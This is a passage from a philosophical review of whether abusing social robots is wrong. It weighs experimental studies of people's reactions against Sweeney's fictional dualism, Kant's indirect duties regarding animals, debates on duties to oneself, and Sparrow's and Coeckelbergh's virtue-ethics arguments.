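| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers were clearly angrier about the two-legged robot and the humanoid than about the spider. Their guilt did not differ statistically between the humanoid and the spider. The two-legged robot drew angry expressions most often, and viewers also found it the eeriest. Yang and colleagues relate this to the uncanny valley, the idea that people feel discomfort at robots that look almost but not quite human. They argue that this discomfort made viewers more protective of the robot. The facial data give this argument limited support, since even the two-legged robot drew an average of less than one angry expression per viewer. Viewers also did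 not rate it as reliably less human than the humanoid, so it is hard to place it in an uncanny valley between the spider and the humanoid.

A more serious problem is that the videos differed in both the robot and what people did to it. The spider suffered the worst damage and drew the least anger, which suggests that likeness to a human matters, but pulling off legs one at a time also looks like a test. One viewer guessed that the people were "watching to see if the robot adapted to having shorter legs". The other two videos showed taunts and laughter, which nobody is likely to mistake for a test. Their viewers may therefore have been angrier because they saw bullying, rather than because the robots had two legs.

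Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, classed participants as more progressive if they gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. The sample has the same size, average age and gender split as the 2025 sample, and the anger scores match, so the two papers almost certainly describe one experiment and do not confirm each other. Moral outlook did not significantly alter the pattern of reactions across the three robots, but it was more visible in how people explained their reactions. Less progressive viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid tended to say that the abuse reflected badly on the people doing it, while more progressive viewers also worried about where such behaviour might lead and what robots might one day become.

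Participants' written comments are the most useful part of the 2026 paper for Friedman's argument. One said, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." Another thought the treatment of the spider was morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it", and could not explain why. Both felt as if the robot mattered while denying that it had feelings, and the second also denied that anyone had done wrong.

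### Judgements that the abuse is wrong

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared moral judgements about human and robot victims. They used a spoof video by Corridor Digital in which people bully what looks like Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics. The film-makers had recorded a human actor and replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so the same acts existed in two versions. The researchers cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 of them the bullies insult, taunt, kick or shoot the victim, and in the other two the victim fights back. Each participant saw only one version and rated the behaviour in every clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

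The 59 people who saw the human victim rated the abuse 2.40 on average, and the 68 who saw the robot rated it 2.53. Both averages lie between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not statistically significant. Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered abusing a robot to be as immoral as abusing a human. The data do not quite support this, because a study of 127 people can easily miss a modest difference. The researchers had also excluded 39 of their original 166 participants, mostly for finding the clips unrealistic. With everyone included, participants rated abuse of the robot as slightly more acceptable than abuse of the human, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.076).

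The human version is also an odd comparison. The actor moves stiffly because he is standing in for a machine, and he fights back after one of the bullies fires a gun at him. Viewers who sensed that nobody was really hurting him may have judged his treatment more mildly than real violence. In the same year, Küster and Swiderska found a clear difference with their still pictures. On a scale from 1 for definitely wrong to 7 for definitely right, participants rated pointing a taser at the human face 2.29 on average and pointing it at the robotic face 3.63. It is safer to say that people disapprove of abusing robots than that they disapprove of it as much as they do of abusing humans.

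Bartneck and Keijsers did find a significant difference when the victim fought back. Participants rated the human's retaliation at 3.74 and the robot's identical retaliation at 2.99, mainly because they saw the robot's behaviour as more abusive. The researchers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but do not have an equal right to defend themselves. They compare this with an earlier study in which children saw an experimenter shut the robot Robovie in a closet despite its protests. Among the 15-year-olds, a narrow majority objected to treating Robovie like this, but very few thought it should be paid or allowed to vote. Many people similarly think it is acceptable to own and even kill animals, but not to mistreat them.

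People can disapprove of abusing a robot even if they doubt that it feels pain. In two experiments published in 2024, Wieringa and colleagues asked participants how morally right Dr Richardson's actions were, from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). The stabbing averaged 2.33 and 2.72 in the two experiments, and the oiling averaged just over 5. The same participants mostly denied that George could feel pain. Whether George had emotional abilities made a large difference to how much pain they thought George could feel, but no significant difference to how wrong they thought the stabbing was. These results count against an inference that Bartneck and Keijsers drew from their own study. They think their participants probably saw the robot as humanlike, since anyone who thought it could feel nothing should have judged the abuse less harshly.

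Some of the disapproval concerns the abuser rather than the robot. Participants who read about the stabbing also rated Dr Richardson as much less helpful and caring towards others. This effect was far larger than the change in George's perceived pain. One of Yang and colleagues' participants asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" People who reason this way condemn the act because of what they think it reveals about the person, and they could do so even if the robot didn't seem conscious to them at all.

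### Sweeney's objection from belief

The experiments therefore show that people have feelings and make judgements about robots, though they mostly do not believe that robots can suffer. Sweeney thinks it matters that they lack this belief, and her account of their feelings does not require it.

In Sweeney's fictional dualism model, a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. Readers of a novel receive a character from its author, and a child invents one for a teddy bear. A robot's character comes partly from its makers, who supply the movement, look and sounds, and partly from its owner, who fills in the wants and fears. Someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa pities a character who wants to get out. The pity is a real emotion about a fictional object, like a cinema audience's grief over a death on the screen. People can also step back from the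 fiction and remind themselves that the robot is only a machine. Sweeney developed the model further in *Social Robots* (2023).

The model explains why people feel empathy for a robot but not for a wedding ring or a favourite bicycle. They may be attached to all three and sad to see any of them damaged, but they imagine an inner life only for the robot. The model also explains the divided reactions that Yang and colleagues recorded. A viewer can feel bad for a robot and say that it has no feelings without being confused, just as someone can cry at a film while knowing that the actor is fine.

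Sweeney objects to the idea that cruelty to robots carries over to people. As Flattery presents the objection, we believe that animals cry out because they are in pain, and we explicitly believe that robots do not. Someone who keeps kicking a dog gets used to hurting a creature he believes can suffer, while a man who keeps kicking his robot gets used only to ignoring a sound he believes is a recording. When his brother cries out, the man believes the pain is real, so his habit of ignoring the robot need not carry over to his brother.

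The man might have separate habits for beings he believes can feel and things he believes cannot. Or he might have a single habit that depends on what he believes, as a driver brakes for a child in the road but not for a plastic bag. In either case, years of kicking the robot might not change how he responds to people. That would weaken Friedman's argument as well as the worry about later victims, because a man whose responses have not changed has not obviously suffered moral harm.

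### Flattery's reply

Flattery replies that belief plays a smaller role than the objection implies. He thinks our first moral reactions depend mainly on how a thing looks and behaves, and much less on our considered opinion about whether it can feel. A cry or a flinch triggers the reaction before the opinion has much influence. If someone regularly suppresses the reaction, it may weaken or disappear. This matters for how we treat people because we don't have time to deliberate about every encounter and rely on quick reactions to stop us from hurting one another.

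On this account, believing that the cry is a recording does not protect the man, because he overrides the same impulse that his brother's cry would trigger.

Flattery also considers a related objection, which he derives from remarks by Robert Sparrow. According to this objection, violence towards a robot makes someone more likely to be violent towards people only if the act represents violence towards a person in the attacker's mind. Flattery answers that people often react to a robot's apparent pain without consciously thinking of a human victim. They may be representing one unconsciously, in which case violence towards any robot that is lifelike enough meets the condition. If they are not, their moral reaction evidently does not depend on such a representation.

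He supports the reply with evidence from the studies from 2007 to 2015, the Pleo workshops and the public response to incidents such as the kicking of Spot and the destruction of hitchBOT. In each case, he argues, people reacted morally to how a robot was treated, even though they almost certainly did not believe it was sentient.

The newer experiments support him on this point and improve on his evidence by recording what participants believed. Wieringa and colleagues asked about pain directly and got mostly denials, and some of Yang and colleagues' participants reported the feeling and the disbelief in the same sentence. The averages are still consistent with a minority having thought that the robot could feel something. That minority may account for much of the strongest reaction, but none of these studies reports whether the angriest viewers were also the ones who doubted that the robot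 was a mere machine.

The evidence is weaker for Flattery's claim that reactions follow behaviour. In the 2015 hammer experiment, the toy behaved the same way for everyone, and a story made people hesitate. This fits Sweeney's model rather better than Flattery's, because a story adds to the fictional character without changing the behaviour. The 2024 experiments also support Flattery only partly. Participants condemned the stabbing of a robot they thought could not feel pain, which suggests that moral judgement does not depend much on beliefs about feelings. But they condemned it no more when the robot could show fear than when it could not, which would be unexpected if displays of emotion drove the judgement. Flattery could fairly answer that these people only read about George, and that a considered judgement of a written story is a poor measure of how someone reacts to a cry.

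Believing that a robot can't feel also appears to weaken the reaction in some people. Several viewers of the spider video said that it was only a machine, and one said it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". This is consistent with Flattery's claim, which is only that reactions are less sensitive to belief than to behaviour. To measure how much less, researchers would need to show everyone the same robot giving the same cries and vary only what participants believed about its feelings. None of the experiments described here did this. Even the two versions of George differed both in the emotions it showed and in what readers were likely to believe about its inner life.

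Fictional dualism and Flattery's account are largely compatible. On both accounts, people can react strongly to things they know cannot suffer, but they differ on what happens to someone who repeatedly overrides that reaction. Sweeney's comparison with fiction is less reassuring than it first appears, because a cinema audience gives in to its pity and does not commit the violence it watches. An actor who strangles Desdemona eight times a week is a closer comparison. We do not expect him to become callous, but he sees her get up and take a bow each night, and he tries to make her death seem terrible, whereas the man with the robot is trying to make its cries not matter.

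Most participants in these experiments only watched or read about someone else abusing a robot. The Pleo workshop and the hammer experiment asked people to do it themselves, and many hesitated or refused. People who persistently abuse robots may not react this way. Flattery argues that mistreating a robot harms only someone who reacts to its apparent suffering and then overrides the reaction. If the man kicks his robot because its cries have never affected him, he has no reaction to override, so by this account the abuse does not harm him.

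## Kant's indirect duties, from animals to robots

Flattery's account, in which people damage their moral reactions by overriding them, goes back to Immanuel Kant, who applied the idea to animals. Kant thought that people owe animals nothing but still must not be cruel to them. Many philosophers who object to robot abuse for the sake of humans have borrowed from him. But Kant gave two reasons for avoiding cruelty, and the cruel person is the one wronged in only one of them.

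### What Kant said about animals

In his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as notes taken by his students, Kant taught that animals are not self-conscious and exist merely as means to human ends, so duties towards them are indirect duties towards humanity. His main example is a dog that has served its master faithfully and grown too old to work. A master who shoots the dog does not fail in any duty to it, "for the dog cannot judge", but he damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. He thought that someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

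Kant illustrated this with a 1751 series of engravings by William Hogarth. In them, a child torments a dog or a cat, then as a man runs over a child with his cart, and finally commits murder. Kant also claimed that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries because they were used to seeing death and had become hardened.

Hogarth's character is cruel from the start and gets worse, while a doctor means well but becomes hardened through exposure. If the doctor is the better model, an engineer who kicks robots all day to test their balance may become hardened too, however good her motives.

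The only text Kant himself published on the subject is section 17 of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which Svoboda quotes at length in *Duties Regarding Nature*. Kant writes that treating animals violently and cruelly goes against a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his feeling for their suffering and so gradually uproots a natural tendency that helps him behave morally towards other people. He allows people to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to make them work within their strength, but he condemns agonising experiments that serve only speculation when researchers could reach the same end without them. He even thinks that gratitude to an old horse or dog for its long service is part of a person's duty to himself.

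The same section discusses things that cannot suffer. Someone inclined to destroy beautiful crystals or plants for no reason also acts against a duty to himself, because he weakens his disposition to love something without wanting to use it. In the lectures, Kant had given a more practical reason not to destroy things, that somebody else might have a use for them.

### Two arguments against cruelty

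In the lectures, Kant objects to cruelty to animals mostly because it makes people harsher to one another, and people have duties to one another. In section 17, he argues that the cruel person breaches a duty to himself.

Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, considers the argument from later victims the weaker of the two. That argument would no longer give anyone a reason to avoid cruelty to animals if somebody proved that such cruelty had no effect on how people treat each other. She thinks the duty to oneself does not have this weakness, and she supports her reading by pointing to where Kant placed the passage on animals in the book. Kant separates duties to oneself from duties to others, and perfect duties, most of which forbid particular acts, from imperfect duties, which require people to adopt an aim but leave them some choice about how to pursue it. If cruelty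 to animals were wrong because of its later human victims, the passage would belong with the duties to others, but Kant put it among the perfect duties to oneself. Baranzke concludes that the cruel person fails to live up to his own dignity as a moral being, regardless of any later effect on his character or on other people.

Svoboda agrees that later victims are not Kant's main concern, but he thinks that cruelty to animals violates a different duty to oneself, which he identifies by elimination. The perfect duties to oneself forbid such things as suicide, drunkenness, lying, avarice and servility, and a person can torture a cat without doing any of these or neglecting his talents. The only duty left is the imperfect duty to increase one's own moral perfection, which includes cultivating a virtuous disposition. A person can decline to volunteer at an animal shelter without breaching this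 duty, since he can improve himself in other ways, but torturing animals for fun breaches it because it wears down his benevolence and sensitivity to suffering.

The disagreement matters for robots because only Svoboda's version depends on what cruelty in fact does to people. Kant's wording favours Svoboda, since Kant says that cruelty is contrary to duty because it dulls a feeling, which is an effect. But Baranzke can point to the position of the passage, which Svoboda's argument by elimination does not explain.

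Svoboda's version still requires less evidence than the argument from later victims. He recalls a man Kant describes elsewhere, who is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering but helps people out of duty. Someone might deaden his sympathy through cruelty to animals and then treat everyone well for the rest of his life, also out of duty. His cruelty would have made his own character worse even though it never led him to mistreat other people.

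Friedman's claim that people are the patients of their own acts depends on a duty to oneself. If cruelty is wrong only because it leads to later victims, the cruel person owes it to those victims to stop, and his hardened character matters only because it endangers them. Flattery lists Friedman among the philosophers who defend this argument from later victims for robots, at least to some extent, but the argument could succeed without making anyone the patient of his own act.

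### Flattery's version for robots

Flattery sets out the argument from later victims in three steps, first for animals and then for robots.

| Step | Indirect Animals Argument | Indirect Robots Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If we regularly treat animals badly, we become more likely to treat humans badly. | If we regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, we become more likely to treat humans badly. |
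| 2 | We ought to avoid things that make us more likely to treat humans badly. | The same |
| 3 | So we ought to avoid treating animals badly. | So we ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly. |

Treating something "badly" here means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. "We" means most people. The first step is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence from outside the argument.

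Flattery assumes the second step without defending it, though it applies to many ordinary acts. A third drink or a stressful job such as policing may make someone more likely to treat people badly. Flattery discusses these examples as a problem for turning the argument into law, but they are equally a problem for the moral argument, because few people think that a police officer does wrong by going to work. The second step is therefore plausible only if the risk of treating people badly is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Police work does enough good to outweigh a modest risk to the officer's temper. Kicking a robot for fun does very little good, so even a small risk to other people might be enough to make it wrong.

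The first step also concerns only people who regularly treat robots badly, while the conclusion is that we should avoid treating them badly at all. A woman who kicks her robot once, after a terrible day, has not formed a habit. A defender could say that every habit starts with a single act and that people are poor judges of which acts will start one. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is weaker than the reason against kicking a robot every day.

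### How philosophers extended the argument to robots

Flattery quotes several philosophers who had already extended Kant's argument from animals to machines. One of them, Susan Anderson, drew on Kant in 2011 to argue that any ethical laws people create must require respectful treatment even of things without moral standing, "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse towards each other. This standard is very demanding, because there is some chance that even swearing at a printer makes a person ruder to colleagues. But Anderson adds that the argument grows stronger the more a machine looks or functions like a human being, which is a reason to give humanoid robots priority over printers.

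Kate Darling, who ran the workshop with the robot dinosaurs, wrote in 2016 that if we treat animals inhumanely "we become inhumane persons", and that this logically extends to companion robots. Her wording is closer to section 17 than to Flattery's first step, because becoming an inhumane person is bad for one's character even if nobody suffers from it later. But the extension to robots follows only if mistreating a robot affects people in much the same way as mistreating an animal.

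Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the philosophers behind the relational view, treats Kant's old dog as a model for other cases. A "Kantian dog", in his sense, is anything that people believe has no moral standing of its own, or whose standing they know nothing about. He asks what reasons the humans around such a thing might give us to treat it well, and finds four, any one of which is enough:

- Other people would see someone who harmed it as a bad person, or as a danger to humans.
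- Somebody is attached to it.
- People play or work with it, and the activity is worth continuing.
- Somebody seriously doubts that it lacks moral standing.

Only the reason about bad character comes from Kant. The others would apply, for example, to a nurse who refrained from hitting a patient's companion robot because the patient was fond of it. Coeckelbergh also changes Kant's reason by making a person's virtue depend partly on how other people see that person. Coeckelbergh therefore doesn't have to prove that robot abuse leads to violence, but other people can be wrong, as when a village might think a man wicked for dismantling his robot for parts but see nothing wrong with the way he beats his horse.

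Kant's remarks about gratitude test how far the comparison between robots and animals holds. He said that a dog's long service deserves a reward, by analogy with human service. Flattery mentions soldiers who grew so attached to their service robots that they wanted damaged ones repaired rather than replaced. If robots were like dogs in every way that mattered to Kant, a soldier who scrapped his robot after years of service would show the same small-mindedness as the master who shoots his dog. Most people would probably accept a duty not to torment lifelike robots more readily than a duty to keep them in retirement. The reason is that a person who torments a crying robot usually has to override some sympathy, but many owners could throw out an old robot without overriding any. The comparison holds only where people respond to robots as they do to animals, and that depends on what is being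 done to the robot as well as on the robot itself.

### Whether it matters that animals suffer

An obvious objection to comparing robots with animals is that a robot, unlike a dog, cannot suffer. David Levy concluded in 2009 that for this reason the comparison is not a sound basis for thinking that robots deserve rights. In 2018 Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio similarly objected that people who argue from animals to robots neglect the fundamental difference between them.

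Flattery thinks this misunderstands the role of suffering in the argument. Kant believed that animals feel and, as Baranzke points out, rejected Descartes's view of them as machines. But he thought that only rational and autonomous beings have moral status, so he based the duty to spare the dog on how cruelty affects people rather than on the dog's pain. In his view, people notice how similar animals are to humans, and the habits they form around animals also affect how they treat humans. If a robot's cries engage the same habits, the argument applies even though the robot feels no pain.

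Flattery is right about how the argument works. Suppose a vet gives a dog a drug that removes all its pain but leaves it yelping and cringing as before. A man who doesn't know about the drug kicks the dog every day. Whatever the kicking does to his character, it would do the same if the dog were in agony. If he knew about the drug, the effect might be different, but because of what he believes, which is Sweeney's objection, rather than what the dog feels.

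Real suffering could still make an indirect difference. Someone who enjoys cruelty may want a victim that truly suffers, and a robot might bore him, so the people who abuse robots could have rather different motives and prospects from those who abuse animals. Real pain also tends to have more visible consequences. A beaten dog limps, stops eating and cowers when its owner comes home, and he has to ignore this for days. Many robots would cry out once and then greet him cheerfully. Flattery's argument partly answers this point because it covers only sentient-like robots, but such a robot could still be much easier to mistreat than a dog.

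On the properties view, Levy's objection succeeds against the claim that robots deserve rights for their own sake, but Flattery defends protecting robots only for the sake of humans. The objection also explains why the animal argument may seem more convincing than it should. Most people already think torturing a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, so they readily accept any argument that it is wrong. Arthur Schopenhauer complained that Kant wanted people to pity animals only for practice, but this complaint is much weaker when the thing we pity feels nothing.

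Kant's argument about crystals and plants fits robots poorly, even though, unlike his argument about animals, it concerns things without feelings. Baranzke says that only the duty to ourselves restrains how we treat such things. Kant worried that people would lose the ability to love beautiful natural things without wanting to use them, but a robot is an artefact built for use, and it may be ugly. Widening the duty to cover all pointless destruction would protect a robot no more than a vase, and it would not cover kicks that leave no mark.

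Kant's example of the crystals shows that he thinks a person can breach a duty to himself by how he treats something that feels nothing. The reason kicking a robot might be such a breach has to come from his argument about animals, that cruelty to them dulls our sympathy. A robot has no feelings, like a crystal, but it arouses our feelings as a dog does.

### Whether anyone can owe a duty to themselves

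If I owe you five dollars, you can tell me to forget about it. If I owe myself five dollars, I can let myself off whenever I like, and it is hard to see how a debt like that binds me. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer, who should not be confused with Peter Singer, used this puzzle to argue that duties to oneself are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives his argument in three premises:

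1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against the first.
2. Anyone with a right against a person can give it up and so release that person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

The first two premises imply that if I had a duty to myself, I could release myself from it. According to the third, I cannot. Singer thought that people who say they owe it to themselves to do something are speaking loosely, and mean that they have every right to do it and would be foolish not to. On his view, a man who makes himself callous by kicking his robot may be foolish, but he does not wrong himself.

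Singer's argument allows for duties that concern oneself but are owed to someone else. The encyclopedia's example is a person who promises a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. The duty concerns only what he wears, but he owes it to his friend. Similarly, if the man with the robot had promised his brother to control his temper, he would wrong his brother by breaking the promise, but that would not make him the patient of his own act.

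Kant himself recognized that a duty to oneself would be a contradiction if the self that imposes the duty and the self that has to obey it were the same in the same sense. His solution, as Baranzke explains it, is that each person lays down the moral law as a rational being and has to follow it as a natural being. The law does not depend on what the person wants, so he cannot escape it by wanting to. This solution works only for those who accept this view of the self, and many people who worry about the mistreatment of robots do not accept it.

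A more popular reply rejects one of Singer's first two premises and does not need a divided self. Unlike a creditor, who can cancel my debt, my neighbours cannot release me from a duty to care about them for the right reasons, because they cannot choose to stop mattering. Kant's followers say that duties to oneself cannot be waived either. On this view, the man could accept the risk to his character and still have a duty to avoid it. Critics ask whether something that nobody can claim, waive or enforce is a duty or just a good quality to have.

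Paul Schofield replies that the duty is owed to someone who could make a claim, the same person at a later time. In his view, a young smoker owes it to her older self not to give her lung cancer. A man who kicks his robot might likewise owe something to his later self. But his later self may be content with being callous, and then it is unclear what he would complain about. He would have a clearer complaint if his callousness had ended his marriage.

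Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, in *Wronging Oneself*, offer a bolder defence. They accept that we can release ourselves from duties to ourselves, and argue that we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against anyone else. On their view, we rarely violate our own rights because we normally consent to what we do to ourselves. Pinching your own arm is like pinching a friend who has agreed to it. We wrong ourselves only when our consent is missing, invalid or not enough.

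Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt insist on comparing cases that differ only in whether the person acts on himself or on someone else. Suppose a trainer invites an adult to kick a crying robot every evening for a year, and both understand that this may make the adult callous. If the adult agrees freely, the trainer does not seem to violate his rights. By the same standard, a man who understands the risk and kicks his own robot does not violate his own rights. If the adult did not know the risk, he agreed to the kicking but arguably not to the change in his character. A man who has never considered how kicking his own robot might affect him is in a similar position.

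This would be a strange result for Friedman, because the man might wrong himself while ignorant of the danger but stop wronging himself once somebody explains it and he decides to carry on. She could avoid the result if people had a right not to have their character corrupted and could not waive it. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt are open to the idea that some rights cannot be waived, but she would have to show that this right is one of them. A duty that nobody can waive, as in the more popular reply to Singer, suits her argument better.

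### The private kick

Neither of Kant's arguments depends on anyone seeing a man repeatedly kick his own robot at home. Whatever the kicking does to his character will still be with him at work the next morning. Three of Coeckelbergh's four reasons are less useful here, because nobody is attached to the robot or works with it, and the man has no doubts about its status. The remaining reason applies only if we ask what people would think of him if they knew.

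The table compares the two arguments in several versions of the case. The comparison is based on Svoboda's reading of the duty to oneself and on the assumption, which Singer denies, that such duties exist.

| Version of the case | Argument from later victims | Duty to oneself |
|---|---|---|
| He kicks the robot every day and lives among other people | Counts against it, if the habit makes him more likely to hurt them | Counts against it, if the habit makes his character worse |
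| He does the same on an island where he will never meet anyone again | Does not apply | Counts against it, if the habit makes his character worse |
| He kicks it once and never again | Gives a weak reason at most | Gives a weak reason, unless one kick can damage his character |
| He kicks it every day to test its balance | Applies if exposure alone hardens people | Applies only if the testing damages his character and is unnecessary |

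In the last version, the arguments can recommend different things. If Kant was right about butchers and doctors, the tester may become a danger to others despite his good purpose, so the argument from later victims gives him a reason to let a machine do the kicking. The duty to oneself, as Svoboda understands it, forbids only unnecessary harm, so it may allow him to kick the robot himself. Kant similarly thought that researchers who experimented on living animals acted cruelly but could justify it by their aim.

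The hardest case for both arguments is again the man whom the robot's cries have never affected. Kicking the robot might give him a taste for violence, which would be bad for him and possibly for others. But if the kicking leaves him exactly as he was, it doesn't endanger other people or damage his character.

On Baranzke's reading, the man who kicks the robot could still be breaching a duty to himself, since she does not make the duty depend on any effect. But she would need to explain what is undignified about the kick. Svoboda quotes a later lecture in which Kant called any tormenting of animals "demeaning to ourselves", and an animal's suffering easily explains why tormenting it might demean the person who does it. The robot does not suffer, so anything demeaning about the kick would have to lie in the man's attitude, such as what he wants or enjoys when he hears the cry.

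## Whether cruelty to a robot is a vice in itself

If anything is demeaning about kicking a robot in private, it is probably the attitude of the person who does it. Virtue ethicists, who often draw on Aristotle, judge people by their character traits, including virtues such as kindness and courage and vices such as cruelty. These traits cover what people tend to feel, want and enjoy as well as what they do. A virtue ethicist can therefore criticise a man for enjoying a robot's cries even if he never hurts anyone.

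Suppose three people give the same humanoid robot the same kick. An engineer wants to know whether it will regain its balance, an actor is filming a scene in which his character attacks a household robot, and a man at home enjoys hearing it cry. Each time, the robot recoils and plays the same recorded cry. All three know that it feels nothing, and none goes on to hurt anybody. If only the man at home does something vicious, his motives or beliefs must explain why, because everything else is the same.

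### Revealing a vice, building one and exercising one

The virtue argument contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others. The man's kick may show that he was already cruel, it may make him crueller, or it may be cruel in itself, whatever it shows or changes. The third claim has everyday parallels. For example, someone who gloats in private over a rival's illness is being spiteful at that moment, although the rival is no worse off and the gloating may have no lasting effect on anyone.

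Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, think mistreating a robot is blameworthy because it reveals a defect in the abuser's character and because it encourages vice in the abuser and in anyone who copies him. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, argues that the act can be vicious in itself, because the person's emotions and dispositions are enough to make it so. He writes that "only a cruel person would take pleasure in 'torturing' a robot".

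These claims need different support. We can't tell what a kick reveals about the man unless we know why he did it and whether he makes a habit of it, since a single act is weak evidence of character. To learn how the kick affects his character, we would have to compare him before and after. The claim that a kick is cruel in itself needs no data on later behaviour, but it depends on the view that a pleasure can be vicious even when it harms nobody. Not all philosophers accept that view. Stephen Kershnar, for example, argues that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts need not reflect badly on someone's character.

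Friedman's argument depends on the claim that mistreating robots shapes a person's character, because a kick that only reveals a man's cruelty doesn't make his character worse. A kick that is cruel in itself is bad behaviour, but it harms his character only if it makes him a worse person. The virtue argument can therefore condemn the man without showing that his act harmed him.

### What the robot represents

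Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, discusses a more disturbing act, in which a man has sex with a lifelike female robot that refuses and struggles. Since the robot feels nothing and cannot really consent or refuse, he rapes nobody. But Sparrow argues that the act represents the rape of a woman. He opposes building such robots because using them may make real rape more likely and expresses disrespect for women, and because enjoying it shows a serious defect of character.

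Sparrow finds the worry that these robots would encourage real rape convincing. Companies spend billions on advertising because linking a product with pleasure sells it, and these robots would link rape with pleasure. But he doubts that this argument will persuade people who do not already agree, because researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography affect behaviour. The objection from character is useful to him because it does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

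Sparrow rejects the idea that sex with a robot represents only sex with a robot. Nobody can rape a robot, he argues, so programming one to refuse would be pointless unless its refusal represented a woman's. He also denies that users decide what their acts represent, because he thinks the meaning of an action, like that of a sentence, depends on how a community understands it. On this view, even a man who desires robots as robots, and not as substitutes for women, would be representing sex with a woman as long as people like him were a small minority. Sparrow thinks designers could avoid the problem by making sex robots look so much like machines that nobody would take them to represent people.

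Whom a robot represents can also matter when someone hits it. Sparrow imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black, who speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Many people would call this racist, and it could be racist only because of whom the robots represent. In another of his examples, someone builds a robot that looks like a former partner and sexually assaults it. This seems wrong even if the former partner never finds out. If so, even a private act could wrong another person, but only when the robot represents a particular individual.

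What an act represents to other people is weaker evidence of character. Even if most people took any kick at a humanoid to represent an attack on a person, that would be no reason to think the engineer cruel for kicking one. Similarly, a man who desires robots as robots may do something that others find degrading to women without enjoying the thought of degrading anyone. The public meaning of his act may be a good reason for him to stop, but we need to know what he enjoys about it to judge his character.

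Flattery drew an objection from Sparrow's remarks, that abusing a robot carries over to people only if the abuse represents violence towards a person. Flattery's answer assumes that the representation has to be in the abuser's mind, consciously or not. That answer is effective against someone who thinks he can safely smash robots as long as he avoids picturing a person, but less effective against Sparrow, who thinks the community determines what an act represents.

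The virtue argument does not depend on carry-over, so it does not need Flattery's answer. But the man's state of mind matters to whether he is cruel. If he enjoys the cry as the sound of someone in pain, he has a victim in mind, even if only an imaginary one. It would be strange to call him cruel if he enjoys it as a toddler enjoys a squeaky toy, because he then has no victim in mind.

### Why cruelty might count when kindness does not

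Sparrow does not think kindness to a robot shows a virtue, even if cruelty to one shows a vice. He imagines someone who pats their robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and always speaks to it gently. He sees nothing wrong with this, but he is not inclined to admire it.

His first explanation is that we are right to be quicker to condemn than to praise. He follows Aristotle in thinking that there are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, and adds that failing to notice a vice does more damage than failing to notice a virtue. So we judge failed attempts to harm and to help differently. Attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even when the would-be murderer is hopelessly incompetent, but an equally incompetent attempt to help makes us wonder whether the person really cared. Neither cruelty nor kindness to a robot can have its intended effect, but on this account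 that failure counts mainly against the kindness.

The comparison with attempted murder works only if the person thinks the robot can suffer. A man who stabs what he knows is a shop dummy has not attempted murder. The man at home enjoys pretending to cause pain, but he knows that his robot is a machine, so he is not trying to cause any. Sparrow can still call this cruel, but only because the man takes pleasure in the pretence.

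Sparrow's second explanation relies on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what a good life involves and how to act on that in a particular situation. According to Aristotle, every virtue requires practical wisdom. Practical wisdom requires some knowledge of how the world works, so a practically wise person would know that a robot cannot benefit from kindness and would direct their kindness elsewhere. Vice does not require practical wisdom, so cruelty can be real even when its target is unsuitable, as a robot is.

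Sparrow allows two exceptions. Someone who comforts a robot dog that they could reasonably mistake for a real one might be genuinely kind, though in 2020 he thought engineers were a long way from building robots that people would mistake for real dogs for more than a moment. And someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may do so out of concern for real dogs, which would be evidence of a kind disposition. Sparrow does not extend this to patting, because he finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs. But a widow who pats her robot dog because it reminds her of the dog she and her husband used to own is arguably expressing affection for a real dog.

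Sparrow based the asymmetry on his own intuitions and on reactions at conferences, and regretted that he had not yet tested it formally. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports the first experiment on whether observers condemn vice towards robots more than they praise virtue towards them. The experiment did not confirm the asymmetry, and participants' judgements best fitted a symmetrical relation. Sparrow's claim is about how people should judge, so this result does not refute it. But he addresses his argument mainly to readers who share his intuitions, and there may be fewer of them than he thought.

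### Coeckelbergh's reply

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) argues that we should treat virtue and vice more symmetrically. If people are slow to praise kindness, including kindness to robots, he thinks they should praise it more. He also argues that vice, like virtue, requires knowledge. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to know how to do it, what the target is like and why the act is wrong. He thinks someone who picks up a bad habit without realising it is bad is probably not vicious at all.

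This seems too lenient. Many bullies think their victims deserve it, and we still call them cruel. But the man who kicks his robot and the woman who pats her robot dog may have equally accurate beliefs about what a robot is. If she knows the dog is a machine, Sparrow cannot call her deluded. He has to say that she is unwise to be kind to something that cannot benefit from it, which is a much milder criticism.

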